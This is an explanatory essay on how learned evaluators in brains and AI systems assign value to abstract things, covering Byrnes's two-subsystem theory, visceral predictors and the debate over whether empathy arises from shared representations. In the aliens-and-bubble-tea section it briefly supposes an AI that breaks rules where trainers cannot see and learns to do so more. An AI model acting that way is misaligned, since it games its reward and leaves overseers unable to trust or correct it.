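# How learned evaluators in brains and AI systems judge abstract things that innate signals never labelled

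## How can a brain value things its innate signals cannot detect?

Humans and other animals are born with circuits that react to a fairly short list of things, including pain, sweetness, warmth, looming shapes and faces. Genes specify these circuits, and the reactions and rewards they produce are *innate signals*. Most of what adults care about is not on the list. Someone may lose sleep over an unjust verdict against a stranger in another country after reading a few lines about it on her phone, though no innate circuit detects verdicts. Something she learned must carry value to the verdict from things that innate circuits do detect.

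A brain can value such things using a *learned evaluator*, which is any learned system that assigns value to a situation or a thought, or that predicts an innate signal from it. Brains seem to contain many of them. AI developers build them too, because they want machines to produce helpful or honest answers and nobody can write a simple detector for helpfulness. In both brains and machines, the evaluator learns from a limited set of cases and then has to judge others.

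### Why genes cannot wire value to a verdict

A skittering spider casts an image on the retina, and the retina connects to the brainstem in much the same way in everyone, so a circuit could evolve that detects a certain pattern of size and motion and triggers a startle. Sweetness is even easier to detect because its receptors are on the tongue. But a child learns the concept of a verdict from years of talk, school and television, and the neurons that come to represent it will differ from one person to the next. A gene for being upset by unjust verdicts would have to specify a connection from those neurons before it was determined which neurons they would be.

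The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this argument with an analogy in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI that values trees. The AI will learn a decent concept of a tree somewhere in a large network, but the engineers cannot write a program before training that will find this concept and count the trees the AI believes exist. Turner thinks the genome has the same problem with the concept of death. Sensory input has a predictable "neural address", so genes could connect a cute-face detector to cells in the retina. Learned concepts have no predictable address, so he infers that genes cannot build a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about her family, about cheating on her partner, or about someone outranking her.

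Turner argues against the idea that concepts form in the same relative place in every brain, where a circuit could check for them. People blind from birth develop dramatically different functional areas, so a circuit that checked where sighted people's brains represent the concept of a person would check the wrong place. If blind people care about others anyway, such a circuit does not explain why. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some other kind of detector for thoughts about people below 4 percent. After a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, he gave an 8 percent chance that genes can access several interesting mental events, and he later cut that to 3 percent. These estimates are one person's hunches, and the evidence from blindness counts only against detectors that rely on location.

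One reader of Turner's essay replied that evolution has solved this problem repeatedly through "proxy matching". Genes specify a crude detector that happens to fire at the same time as the right learned circuit at some critical stage, and the learned circuit then takes over. Imprinting is the standard example. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, goslings fix on a salient object and follow it from then on. In nature the object is nearly always their mother, but goslings have also imprinted on boots and boxes. The reader accepts Turner's narrow point that genes cannot access the learned concept directly, but describes a way they can do so indirectly. It is harder to say how far this indirect access extends.

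Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, raised a related problem in cognitive science when he asked how the symbols in a formal system could mean anything to the system itself. He compared the task to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to more entries. He proposed tying elementary symbols to detectors that pick out features of sensory input. He thought some of these detectors might be innate, but most had to be learned because evolution could hardly have anticipated every category people would need.

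Learned concepts already connect to the world well enough for thinking, but value also requires a connection to the circuits behind fear, warmth or shame. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, works through an example in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. An acquaintance says something about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and it stings. Genes can't wire the relevant neurons to the sting, for the reason Turner gives. Saying that the brain learns the connection is incomplete, because a learning algorithm needs a *label*, a signal of what its output should have been, and we would still need to explain how a brain computes the label for an insult. Byrnes admits that one possible response is to reject his whole account of the brain.

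### Two parts of the brain

That account, which Byrnes presents as a hypothesis, divides the brain by whether a part learns its content during life. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) calls the two divisions the "Learning Subsystem" and the "Steering Subsystem". The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that is important for learning from reward), the amygdala and the cerebellum, and he estimates that it makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. It contains the *world model*, the learned representation of how things are and what leads to what. The Steering Subsystem is mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, where genes specify the circuits.

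Byrnes says the learning part "learns from scratch", meaning that early in life its outputs help the animal no more often than chance would. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, he distinguishes this from a blank slate, because genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and the rates at which different regions learn, though not the content.

The division would explain why the brain processes vision twice. For a mouse, an expanding dark blob overhead often means a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that links such a blob directly to running away. Byrnes argues in *Two subsystems* that genes could not have used the visual cortex for this, because the cortex may never learn to represent expanding blobs, and if it does, there is no predicting which neurons will represent them. So the brainstem has its own visual processor, the superior colliculus, which is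 cruder but has the same layout in every mouse. As a result, the steering circuits have no concept of grades, debt or popularity.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes also argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. First, if programmers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing AI, permanently to zero, it will act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. Second, researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate parenting and sociality, just as they have for aggression. Third, by Hume's law no "ought" follows from an "is", so a cortex that only modelled the world would have no goals. The MuZero argument seems right that an agent of that kind needs some source of reward, but it leaves open whether concern for a foreign defendant traces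 back to any particular innate signal. The rodent findings concern much less abstract behaviour, and Hume's law is disputed, as Byrnes acknowledges.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk that is sympathetic to the theory presents anatomical evidence for it. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory places most of the gene-specified machinery. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, each sending signals to its own compartments of the fly's main learning centre, which looks like a way to train many evaluators in parallel. Both findings fit the theory, but neither tests whether such evaluators attach innate reactions to abstract concepts in people. The essay describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

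### A visceral predictor at work

*Visceral predictors* connect the two parts. Each is a learned evaluator that predicts one bodily or innate reaction. Byrnes calls them "short-term predictors" or "thought assessors" and supposes that the brain has hundreds or thousands of them. His example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is the fear of spiders.

The brain starts with an innate detector in the brainstem that responds to skittering shapes and triggers physiological arousal. The detector mistakenly responds to centipedes and may miss a venomous spider that sits still.

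The predictor's *input* is the activity of a great many neurons in the world model, relevant or not: the concept of a spider, the word "spider", the basement, whatever else is on the person's mind. Its *output* is a guess at how strong the arousal is about to be. A fraction of a second later the arousal comes or fails to come, and that is the label. The *error* is the label minus the output. The *update* then strengthens or weakens the connections from whichever inputs were active, to bring the next guess closer. In the simplest version, each connection weight $w_i$ changes by

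$$\Delta w_i = \eta \,(\text{label} - \text{output})\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if input $i$ was active and 0 if not, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

In an invented example, two inputs, "spider" and "basement", start with weights of zero, and $\eta$ is 0.25. A spider runs across the basement floor. The output is 0 and the label is 1, so the error is 1 and both weights rise to 0.25. When this happens again, the output is 0.5, the error is 0.5, and both weights rise to 0.375. The next trip to the basement has no spider. The output is 0.375 and the label is 0, so only the "basement" weight falls, to about 0.28. After enough visits of both kinds, the "spider" weight is close to 1 and the "basement" weight is close to 0.

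Now a friend tells her that there is a spider behind her. She doesn't see anything skittering, so the innate detector doesn't respond. But the words activate her concept of a spider, which is strongly connected to the predictor, and the predictor's output jumps. On Byrnes's account, that output can trigger the arousal by itself, and she flinches.

In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, Byrnes proposes that a prediction can trigger the reaction it predicts because the innate circuit has two modes. Most of the time the circuit is in "defer-to-predictor" mode and turns the predictor's output into the reaction. That output also serves as its own label, so the error is zero and nothing changes as long as the situation stays the same. When the situation changes, the newer output acts as the label for the older one. Sometimes the circuit switches to "override" mode, either because a real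 spider has appeared without warning or because the alarm has lasted a long time and no harm has followed. Overrides bring in labels from outside the loop, so the trip to the empty basement is more complicated than the arithmetic above allows.

Byrnes illustrates the calming kind of override with a story from the therapist David Burns. As a schoolboy afraid of heights, Burns stood terrified at the top of a 12-foot ladder for about 15 minutes, until the fear suddenly vanished. Afterwards he loved climbing ladders. Byrnes thinks a brainstem circuit shut off the alarm, which retrained the predictors. He believes this explanation, though he grants that it feels like "speculation piled on top of speculation".

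A spider may appear while the person is daydreaming about a pop star, and a naive predictor would then associate the arousal with the pop star. Byrnes suggests that the innate detector also forces attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and that this predictor updates only while the person attends to what she sees. He writes that the two-part division and the basic predictor are "rock-solid in my mind", but he is less sure of the part about attention, which is newer. He has not determined where the predictors are, beyond suggesting small clusters of cells in the amygdala and nearby regions.

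### Reward functions, reward models and value functions

AI research has separate names for three things that everyday talk of "reward" runs together.

A *reward function* is the source of the reward signal. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has a simple reward function that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of the game. In Byrnes's account, innate circuits serve as the brain's reward function.

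A *value function* estimates the total future reward to expect from a given state. Halfway through a game, AlphaGo has received no reward, but a network can convert the board position into a number, say 0.4, which means a 70 percent chance of winning. The part of a network that produces this number is called the *value head*, or the *critic* in systems where a separate part chooses actions.

A *reward model* is a learned substitute for a reward function that nobody knows how to write. To build one for a chatbot, developers show people pairs of answers, record which answer people prefer, and train a network to give the preferred one a higher score. The network's scores for new answers then serve as the reward for training the chatbot.

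The visceral predictor most resembles a value function, since it learns to predict a signal that comes from somewhere else. One member of this family of predictors estimates how good or bad a thought is overall, and Byrnes treats it as essentially the brain's value function. Someone who is cold and thinks of a cosy sweater upstairs gets no warmth during the thirty seconds on the stairs, but the high value the predictor assigns to the plan keeps her walking. The other members work the same way for tears, goosebumps or digestive enzymes. Byrnes also suspects that the brain's version predicts the next reward, whenever it comes, rather than the sum of all future rewards used in AI textbooks, because a stubbed toe that hurts for 40 seconds does not strike him as twice as bad as one that hurts for 20.

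In one respect the predictor behaves more like a reward model, because in defer-to-predictor mode its prediction replaces the real signal. *The Frost Hollow Experiments* (2022) describes a close counterpart in AI also, called "Pavlovian control", in which a learned prediction triggers a fixed, reflex-like response, much as an animal that has learned that a bell means food will salivate before the food arrives.

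### Judging cases unlike the training cases

The *training distribution* of a learned system is the range of cases it learned from and how often each came up. A case unlike any of them is *out of distribution*, and a judgement about it is an extrapolation. Suppose a program learns to predict height from age using data only from children between two and ten, who grow about six centimetres a year. It may predict the height of a seven-year-old who was not in the data very well. If it has learned a straight line, though, it will also predict that a forty-year-old is more than three metres tall, because its training data, though accurate, included no one old enough to have stopped growing.

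A large centipede differs slightly from the cases that trained the spider predictor, and a documentary about spiders perhaps differs more. An unjust verdict is far outside the cases that gave any predictor of pain, warmth or fear its first labels. No innate circuit reacts to verdicts as such, so a bad guess about one may go uncorrected. Even the training cases leave room for error, because their labels may fit "spider" and "small thing with many legs" equally well, a problem known as underdetermination.

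### Does the cortex come with content of its own?

All this assumes that the cortex starts out without usable content, and many researchers reject that assumption. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that much of the mind consists of innate modules. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, in *A critique of pure learning* (2019), argues that animals function so well so soon after birth mainly because of innate mechanisms. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and their wiring is largely the same in every individual of an inbred strain, so genes can evidently specify a small nervous system down to single connections.

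The human genome is too small to specify every synapse in the brain. *Lost in translation* puts the genome at roughly 6 × 10⁹ bits and a conservative estimate for the brain's synapses at 10¹⁴, about 17,000 times as much. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) start from the same mismatch but treat it as a puzzle that evolution has solved. Spiders build webs and monkeys fear snakes soon after birth, so a compact genome must be able to produce elaborate circuits. A rough innate sketch of, say, another person would need far fewer bits than a complete list of synapses.

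Byrnes first replies that innate behaviour may come from outside the cortex. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) gives mice's response to looming shapes as an example of hard-coded behaviour, and Byrnes says this response runs through the brainstem. In the discussion under *The short-term predictor*, he cites a 1982 finding that infant rats without a cortex "appear to suckle normally". He also points to wiring that looks random at a fine scale. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the connections of their learning centre, and an animal can't use randomly mixed signals until it has learned how. The evidence from human infants is less clear. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, and by three months an infant has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

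In his second reply, Byrnes considers a reader's suggestion that genes might set some of a predictor's initial connections, so that it worked passably from birth. He doubts this, but says it would change little, because learning would still supply nearly all the content of the adult network, and what any given neuron would end up representing still could not be predicted from the genes. Turner likewise says that his argument does not require a cortex that learns from scratch. This seems right for verdicts, as nobody proposes an innate concept of a court. The reply is weaker for "person" or "cheat", since evolution could attach value to even a rough innate version of those concepts in the cortex, and an unjust verdict is much closer to "cheat" than to a sweet taste.

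### Candidate routes

Researchers have proposed several ways a brain could come to value things its innate signals cannot detect, and it could use all of them. Value may spread by resemblance, so that things similar to a rewarded thing gain some of its value, though it is unclear whether that value lasts. Circuits for pain and disgust may also respond to social and moral events, in which case an insult would activate some of the same circuits as a burn. The brain may convert very different goods to a common scale, which would let it compare a donation to the defendant's legal fund with dinner. Other people may supply the missing label by telling a child what is shameful or by setting an example she observes. Someone reading about the verdict may also imagine the cell and the locked door vividly enough that her visceral predictors respond, and some of that response may stay attached to the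 verdict.

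## Does value spread by resemblance, and does it last?

The woman reading about the verdict has never stood trial, but people have blamed her for things she didn't do. She has also been frightened and unable to leave a room. Her innate circuits reacted to these experiences at the time. If her brain represents the defendant's trouble in some of the same terms as her own, some of the badness of her experiences may carry over to the defendant's. This is the simplest of the candidate routes, because any evaluator that generalises at all will spread some value to things that resemble its training cases.

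Arguments about whether value spreads by resemblance mostly concern another person's pleasure, which is a simpler case than abstract things. When a friend eats a cookie, no signal travels from his tongue to anyone else's brain. If watching him is still pleasant, that pleasure must have another source.

### Empathy as a by-product

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) that the basic form of empathy is a by-product of how mammal brains learn. He describes the argument as fairly speculative. Many researchers instead assume that empathy is a special ability that evolved because animals that help others tend to get help in return.

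Millidge's argument starts from the fact that the brain has few innate reward signals, while its world model can be in an enormous number of states. Nobody can experience the reward for every state, so the brain needs an evaluator that guesses the value of states it has never been in, including those it only imagines while planning. (Millidge calls this evaluator a "learnt reward model", though it is closer to what AI researchers call a value function.) The world model also has to use storage and experience sparingly, so it does better to represent eating once and add who is eating as a further detail. Millidge reckons that keeping unrelated concepts for "my eating" and "your eating", and doing the same for fear, warmth and everything else, would take at least twice as much of both. With a shared concept, the patterns for "I eat" and "Joe eats" overlap heavily, and an evaluator that gives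 similar outputs for similar inputs will give some value to Joe's meal, even if every reward it learned from was selfish.

A toy example shows how much value spreads. Suppose an evaluator has three inputs, "food", "self" and "other", and learns by the rule given earlier for the spider predictor, in which each active weight changes in proportion to the error. "I eat" activates "food" and "self", while "Joe eats" activates "food" and "other". All weights start at zero, and the label for "I eat" is 10. Each time the learner eats, the weights for "food" and "self" rise by the same amount, until each reaches 5 and they add up to 10. The weight for "other" stays at 0. The evaluator therefore gives "Joe eats" a value of 5, even though the learner has never seen Joe eat.

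With a fourth input for "human", the same training puts a weight of 3.3 on each of the three active inputs. Joe's meal then scores 6.7 and a dog's meal scores 3.3. This matches Millidge's predictions that empathy comes in degrees and is stronger towards beings more like oneself. He cites findings that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to humans. He also expects empathy to grow as world models and evaluators become more capable, but adds that capable evaluators may draw finer distinctions, which would tend to reduce it.

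His boldest prediction is that essentially all mammals should show some empathy, and birds too, because they share the architecture. He points to elephants and dolphins that tend injured companions, apes that console the loser of a fight, and rats that give up food when getting it would shock another rat. One reader of the later debate objected that territorial mammals show no general empathy.

Millidge thinks spillover in the evaluator that predicts reward makes a person want others to do well, while spillover in separate visceral predictors, which handle responses such as flinching and pain, makes a person wince at someone else's injury. Working out what another person feels is a different process. AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans perfectly towards a given goal, could model someone's distress in full without caring at all, because it doesn't need a learned evaluator.

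### Joe's cookie pays nothing

Byrnes thinks this account leaves out the learning that follows. He makes the point most clearly in a comment on *Towards empathy in RL agents and beyond*, a talk by the researcher Marc Carauleanu, who wants to build overlap between self and other into AI agents. Suppose an agent's value function gives 10 to "I'm about to eat a cookie" and, because of the overlap, 2 to "Joe is about to eat a cookie". When Joe eats the cookie, the agent gets a reward of 0, so the learning algorithm lowers the second number. After Joe eats a few more cookies, that number is close to 0 and the agent no longer cares whether he gets one.

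In *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), Byrnes makes the same point with tofu and feta, which look alike and are both eaten with a fork. A child who loves tofu may be pleased when she first sees feta, but only until she tastes it or someone tells her what it is. Liking tofu doesn't make an adult like feta. Byrnes argues that "me eating tofu" and "Ahmed eating tofu" are at least as easy to tell apart, since I taste the tofu and get full only in the first case. A world model good enough to predict those consequences must represent the two cases differently, and the evaluator can use that difference.

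In the toy example, this means adding the label "Joe eats" = 0. The weights now have to satisfy two equations:

$$w_{\text{food}} + w_{\text{self}} = 10, \qquad w_{\text{food}} + w_{\text{other}} = 0$$

Many sets of weights would fit the training data. The learning rule only adds multiples of the two training patterns, (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so it ends at the only solution they can produce, which is 6.7 times the first pattern minus 3.3 times the second.

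| Labels so far | Weights (food, self, other) | "I eat" | "Joe eats" | "Food" alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I eat" = 10 | (5, 5, 0) | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| also "Joe eats" = 0 | (3.3, 6.7, −3.3) | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| also "food" alone = 0 | (0, 10, 0) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Byrnes's prediction holds in the second row. Joe's meal has lost all its value, although "food" is still active in both cases and the representations overlap as much as before. The correction also spreads to Ann's meal, which scores 0 because "other" now has a negative weight, even though the learner never watched Ann eat.

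The 5 in the first row supports Millidge's side, since it needed no special machinery, and so does the 3.3 that remains when nothing marks whose food it is. A thought like "people getting enough to eat" may be a little like that unmarked case. The 3.3 matters for abstract values because very general thoughts may rarely meet a clear label. But it disappears too once the learner gets a label for the unmarked case, and a brain that never stops learning could get one each time the thought occurs and nothing pleasant follows. The verdict could likewise lose any badness it borrows from the reader's own past, because nothing happens to her when the defendant goes to prison.

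Byrnes accepts that thinking about Ahmed's happiness and being happy oneself will always share some neurons, because the concepts share a meaning, but he denies that this shared meaning keeps their value shared too.

### What the two sides agree on

Adults have empathy, so if learning should remove it, something must be maintaining it. Byrnes raised this point in 2023 in the comments under *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, using chocolate as an example. Millidge conceded much of it. He thinks empathy often fades, since people lose a lot of it with age and experience and grow used to sights that once upset them. Where it persists, he suggests, the brain has a mechanism that detects the empathic prediction and delivers real reward, positive if the other person is a friend and negative if he is an enemy. This is close to Byrnes's own view. Byrnes asked how a brain region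 would tell friends from enemies, and the question remained open in the thread.

Carauleanu tried to do without such a mechanism. Monkeys gamble when the stakes are a small amount of juice and become cautious when they are larger. He suggested that people may also treat small empathic rewards as a bet worth taking, with a prediction error too small to undo the habit. Byrnes replied with the example of someone at a buffet who loves chocolate chip cookies and doesn't care for peanut butter ones. She sees a plate labelled "peanut butter", and a trusted friend confirms the label. She doesn't take a cookie in case both are wrong. Joe's cookie is even more obviously not in her own mouth. Carauleanu said that he too suspected the brain has special mechanisms against unlearning, and offered risk tolerance as one candidate, without a worked-out model.

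Flinching is a harder case for Byrnes, who admits that he still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach. He thinks the brain corrects such mistakes only weakly because they do so little harm. If a flash in the corner of the eye has a 2 percent chance of preceding a blow, it is worth tensing up 50 times to be protected once. He also guesses that the brain devotes about 10,000 times as many neurons to judging whether a thought is good or bad as to judging when to cringe, so the first judgement can track much subtler differences. If he is right, wincing at a stranger's injury is poor evidence that the stranger's welfare has acquired value, and much of the support for Millidge's account is weaker because it relies on such reactions.

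### When other people's feelings come with a label

Joe's experiences often bring the observer something, contrary to what the cookie argument assumes, because the same event is happening to both of them. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes builds a third account on such occasions in *Empathy is not in our genes* (2018). She focuses on emotional contagion, the automatic process by which a scream or a frown produces a matching response in the observer's body. She separates it from the slower appraisal that determines whether the observer helps, gloats or leaves. Heyes thinks people acquire contagion through the same associative learning that links a bell to food, whereas most researchers consider it innate.

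A crying baby hears her own crying while she feels distress, so the sound comes to predict the feeling. People don't see their own faces, so the pairing of an expression with a feeling has to come from other people. Football fans see disappointed faces when they are disappointed themselves, and babies see their parents imitate their expressions. According to the studies Heyes cites, Western infants spend about 65 percent of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver, a matching expression occurs about once a minute, and in 79 percent of those matches the caregiver is copying the infant.

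Newborns cry when they hear other newborns cry. Heyes thinks they learn this from hearing themselves cry, though many researchers take it as proof of innate empathy. She notes that newborns cry less when they hear older babies, which her account predicts but an instinct to share distress would not easily explain. One study found that newborns cried most at recordings of themselves. Another found the reverse, which Heyes attributes to boredom, since those babies had produced the recorded cries only 30 seconds earlier. This evidence favours her account but doesn't rule out a crude innate detector for newborn cries.

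Her strongest evidence is from adults. In 1982, Englis and colleagues paired the sight of another person in distress with something pleasant for the observer. After 16 such trials, the observers' faces and bodies showed indifference or reactions that the experimenters described as "envious" and "sadistic". Pairing the other person's distress with the observer's own strengthened the matching response. Similarly, rats freeze when another rat is shocked only if they have been shocked themselves.

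This evidence supports Byrnes in one respect, because it shows that reactions to other people quickly follow the labels. However, the labels in the experiment ran directly against empathy, whereas Joe's cookie just brings nothing. Heyes also gives a reason why matching might persist without special protection. If a friend's smile means good news for the observer half the time, and she can't tell which half, then the accurate value for the smile is half the value of good news. More learning won't change that value while the pattern holds.

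A reader of *Against empathy-by-default* proposed something similar for caring in general: children depend on the people around them, so they learn that other people's well-being predicts their own. Byrnes replied that people drop lessons that stop being true. Driving was illegal and dangerous for him throughout his childhood, but he started without a second thought when he was old enough. He added that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' happiness even while they still depend on it. The reader answered that being nice to people, unlike most childhood rules, stays useful in almost every environment. That may explain a good deal of everyday decency, but it doesn't explain why people care about a defendant who will never hear of them.

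Heyes's account also removes some of the support for Millidge's, because both predict more empathy for similar beings. Heyes expects stronger contagion between similar individuals, because their cries and movements resemble the ones the observer learned from, and between familiar individuals, because they have shared more experiences.

### Generalising before the reward or after it

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes what would make value gained by resemblance last. He distinguishes two places where generalisation can happen and uses the example of a spider to show why the distinction matters.

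A spider in plain view triggers an innate detector, which triggers a negative reward. If the person closes her eyes, the detector stops firing, though the spider is just as dangerous. If the brain generalises only *downstream* of reward, a value function learns to predict the reward and spreads its predictions to similar situations. At first, it gives "spider nearby, out of sight" some of the negative value of "spider in view". But the punishment stops each time she closes her eyes, so the value function learns that closing her eyes solves the problem. The argument is the same as the cookie argument, but the outcome is worse.

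Suppose instead that the brain also generalises *upstream* of reward, in the visceral predictor that feeds the innate circuit. This predictor makes someone flinch when a friend warns her of a spider behind her. When she closes her eyes, she still believes the spider is there, so the predictor still fires and a real negative reward follows. The downstream value function then gets labels confirming that unseen spiders are bad, so more learning makes the aversion more stable.

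In the same way, people can get a reward from a thought alone. Someone might puzzle over a remark for an hour and feel pleasure when they realise that it was a compliment. In the example of Joe's cookie, the reward for believing that Joe is enjoying himself would no longer be 0. If an innate circuit gives a reward of 2 for that belief, the value function settles at 2 and stays there.

The same question applies to the visceral predictor, which is itself a learned evaluator. When the spider or person is not in view, the predictor might get labels that teach it to stop responding.

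### Learning that switches off

Byrnes answers in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the brain lets some predictors learn only at certain moments. He proposes that innate detectors for faces, voices, gait and human touch switch on a single signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of one's own species). A visceral predictor learns which thoughts go with the flag, and can then switch it on when someone is only thinking about another person. Like the spider predictor, it updates only while the person doing the thinking attends to sensory input. During remembering or imagining, it still produces outputs, but its learning rate drops to zero or nearly so. An hour spent thinking about an absent friend therefore doesn't train it to stop switching on the flag for that friend.

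She reads the friend's feelings with a second predictor, which learns from her own body. It learns links that look trivial, such as the one between the concept of feeling stressed and actual bodily stress, and it updates only while she attends to her own bodily state. When the flag comes on, her brain briefly stops attending to her own body, and the feelings active in her world model are the ones she associates with the other person. The predictor responds to these as it would to her own. Because it isn't learning at that moment, the absence of a matching feeling in her own body doesn't count as an error. In Byrnes's example of a tyrannical boss called Zoe, one predictor has learned that meetings with Zoe are stressful for the employee, while another can register that Zoe herself seems stressed today.

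An innate circuit then combines the signals. If the flag is on and the predicted feeling is pleasant, the circuit produces a reward. The reward is larger if the other person seems important, and becomes negative if she seems to be an enemy. The whole process lasts a fraction of a second.

In Byrnes's theory, value also spreads by resemblance. A predictor that learned from one's own pleasure responds to the idea of someone else's, which is the overlap that Millidge described. Byrnes adds a gate that prevents unlearning and a circuit that turns the response into reward. Both additions are compatible with Millidge's suggestion of a mechanism that delivers real reward. The two disagree about whether evolution had to build something specific before people could care about others for longer than a few minutes. Byrnes's argument that it did is the stronger one, although neither of them can identify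 the circuit.

A predictor can also go uncorrected because it supplies its own label, as a visceral predictor does in defer-to-predictor mode (see the previous section). In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes applies this to phobias. If the mere idea of a spider sets off strong arousal, nothing in the brain registers that a particular garden spider was harmless and the alarm unnecessary. The reaction may survive thousands of harmless spiders and give way only to carefully designed exposure therapy. Scott Alexander calls such beliefs "trapped priors". The learned fear is usually weaker than the reaction to the real event, though. Byrnes notes in the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that a spider that actually jumps out is worse than the fear that one might.

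### The aliens and the bubble tea

Byrnes tests the idea with a thought experiment in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Omega, an all-powerful being who hates aliens, offers him a button. Pressing it will prevent 100,000 people from ever contracting HIV, but it will also put a speck of dust in the eye of one intelligent alien, who lives so far away that no signal from there could reach Earth. He presses it, and Omega returns every day with a worse deal. By the tenth day, the button would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for Byrnes's spouse. He refuses, even though nobody would ever find out.

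An ordinary reinforcement learner might not refuse. Byrnes imagines an AI whose reward depends only on what its trainers can observe. It breaks a small rule unnoticed and still gets its reward. Since this keeps working, it learns that breaking rules unnoticed is good in general, and its violations grow. Byrnes also gets something he wants each time he presses the button and never suffers for it, so his values ought to gradually change in the same way.

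He explains the difference by saying that pressing the button would in fact be unpleasant for him, because he knows what would happen to the aliens and the thought displeases him as immediately as a stubbed toe. His innate detectors could not have produced this displeasure directly, since he has never seen the aliens, who may have no faces and speak in gurgles. In 2025 he attributed much of the effect to the gate, which lets people learn compassion when others are physically present without unlearning it when others are absent.

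Readers doubted that people are so reliably compassionate. One expected that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would go on pressing, and thought that police and mutual dependence restrain people more than instinct does. Another pointed out that for most of history hardly anyone objected to slavery, though they could see the suffering. Byrnes largely agreed, but said he was claiming only that such compassion is possible. He thought indifference needs no special explanation, since everyone is indifferent to whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves. The thought experiment is therefore an argument about one kind of motive that some people have, and its only data are people's intuitions about what they would do.

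In July 2026, Byrnes corrected the lesson he had drawn from it. He writes in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) that the original passage wasn't wrong, but that he had mistakenly come to associate paused updating with kindness in general. Pausing on its own produces phobias and risk aversion. He doesn't vaporise the planet because his reward function responds to the right thing, his belief about whether the aliens are happy.

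The correction seems right and follows from the mechanism. A gate preserves whatever the predictor has learned, good or bad. A man who learned as a boy to feel disgust at foreigners, and has avoided them ever since, could keep his disgust for the same reason that someone else keeps her compassion. So the gate can explain why a value lasts, but we need the innate circuit to explain why that value is kindness. Byrnes is least sure of that part of the theory, and calls his specific proposals for social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best". Whether to pause or continue updating such reactions is also a dilemma.

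### Observations that would separate the views

Byrnes doubts that psychology experiments can decide the matter. A reader of *Social drives 1* suggested several, including recording people's facial muscles while they think about an admired rival, and Byrnes replied that either result would be easy to explain afterwards. He argued that nobody knows exactly what a participant is thinking about, and that too many steps separate a facial expression from a circuit in the hypothalamus. His caution is reasonable for his detailed proposals, but the broader accounts make different predictions.

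If people stop wincing by the hundredth punch they watch, their predictors may have learned that the punch never lands on them, or they may have learned to look away because wincing is unpleasant. Byrnes leans towards the second explanation. Pleasant feelings would help separate the two because, as Millidge pointed out, nobody has a reason to look away from shared joy, and on Byrnes's explanation people should seek it out. An experimenter could repeatedly show observers someone else's delight when they gain nothing from it themselves. If their pleasure comes only from the resemblance to their own rewards, it should fade. If a circuit supplies real reward, the pleasure should last, much more so for friends than for rivals.

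Comparing animals or people with different upbringings could test Heyes's account. She argues that a person or animal catches emotions only through signs that have accompanied its own feelings. In her explanation, dogs and their owners catch each other's emotions because they have reacted together to loud noises and welcome visitors. A dog raised without people should therefore be slow to catch human moods. Millidge's account predicts some response at the first encounter if the dog's world model represents human fear and its own fear similarly. Heyes also expects contagion to vary between cultures with how much parents mirror their children. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 63 countries found more empathic concern in collectivist cultures, but it relied on a questionnaire and did not measure mirroring.

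If empathy is a by-product of general evaluation, people with psychopathy, who lack empathy, should also have trouble learning what else is good and bad. Millidge says researchers find this, citing blunted emotion, reckless risk-taking and poor learning from punishment. If empathy needs a dedicated circuit, there could also be people who lack concern for others but evaluate everything else normally. A few well-documented cases of that kind would be strong evidence against his view.

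The most direct test would be to find the circuit. Byrnes suggests starting from an innate face detector in the brainstem, tracing the cells it projects to, and studying them one at a time as candidates for the flag. If silencing one small group of cells ended an animal's interest in its companions' welfare but left its appetite and fear of shocks intact, resemblance alone would not be enough to explain that interest. The learning argument is easier to test in artificial agents. A researcher can give an agent a purely selfish reward and a world model with shared concepts, let it keep learning among other agents, and measure how long it values their success. Carauleanu has reported signs of self-other overlap in trained agents, but one reader was wary of generalising from three-by-three grid worlds.

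## Do pain and disgust circuits judge social and moral events?

People who say that a rejection hurts or that a corrupt judge makes them sick may only be speaking loosely, or their brains may be judging these events partly with the circuits that react to burned skin and rotten food. Connecting a new kind of event to existing circuits would let the brain value it with little new machinery. Part of the distress at an unjust verdict would then come from circuits that evolved for injuries, and part of the revulsion from those that evolved for spoiled meat. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025) links this idea to the theory of "neural reuse", which holds that evolution builds new functions on existing mechanisms.

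Reusing the pain circuit for social events would help explain why insults sting, a puzzle Byrnes raises. If insults reach that circuit, it can provide the missing label, but something else would still have to recognise the insult.

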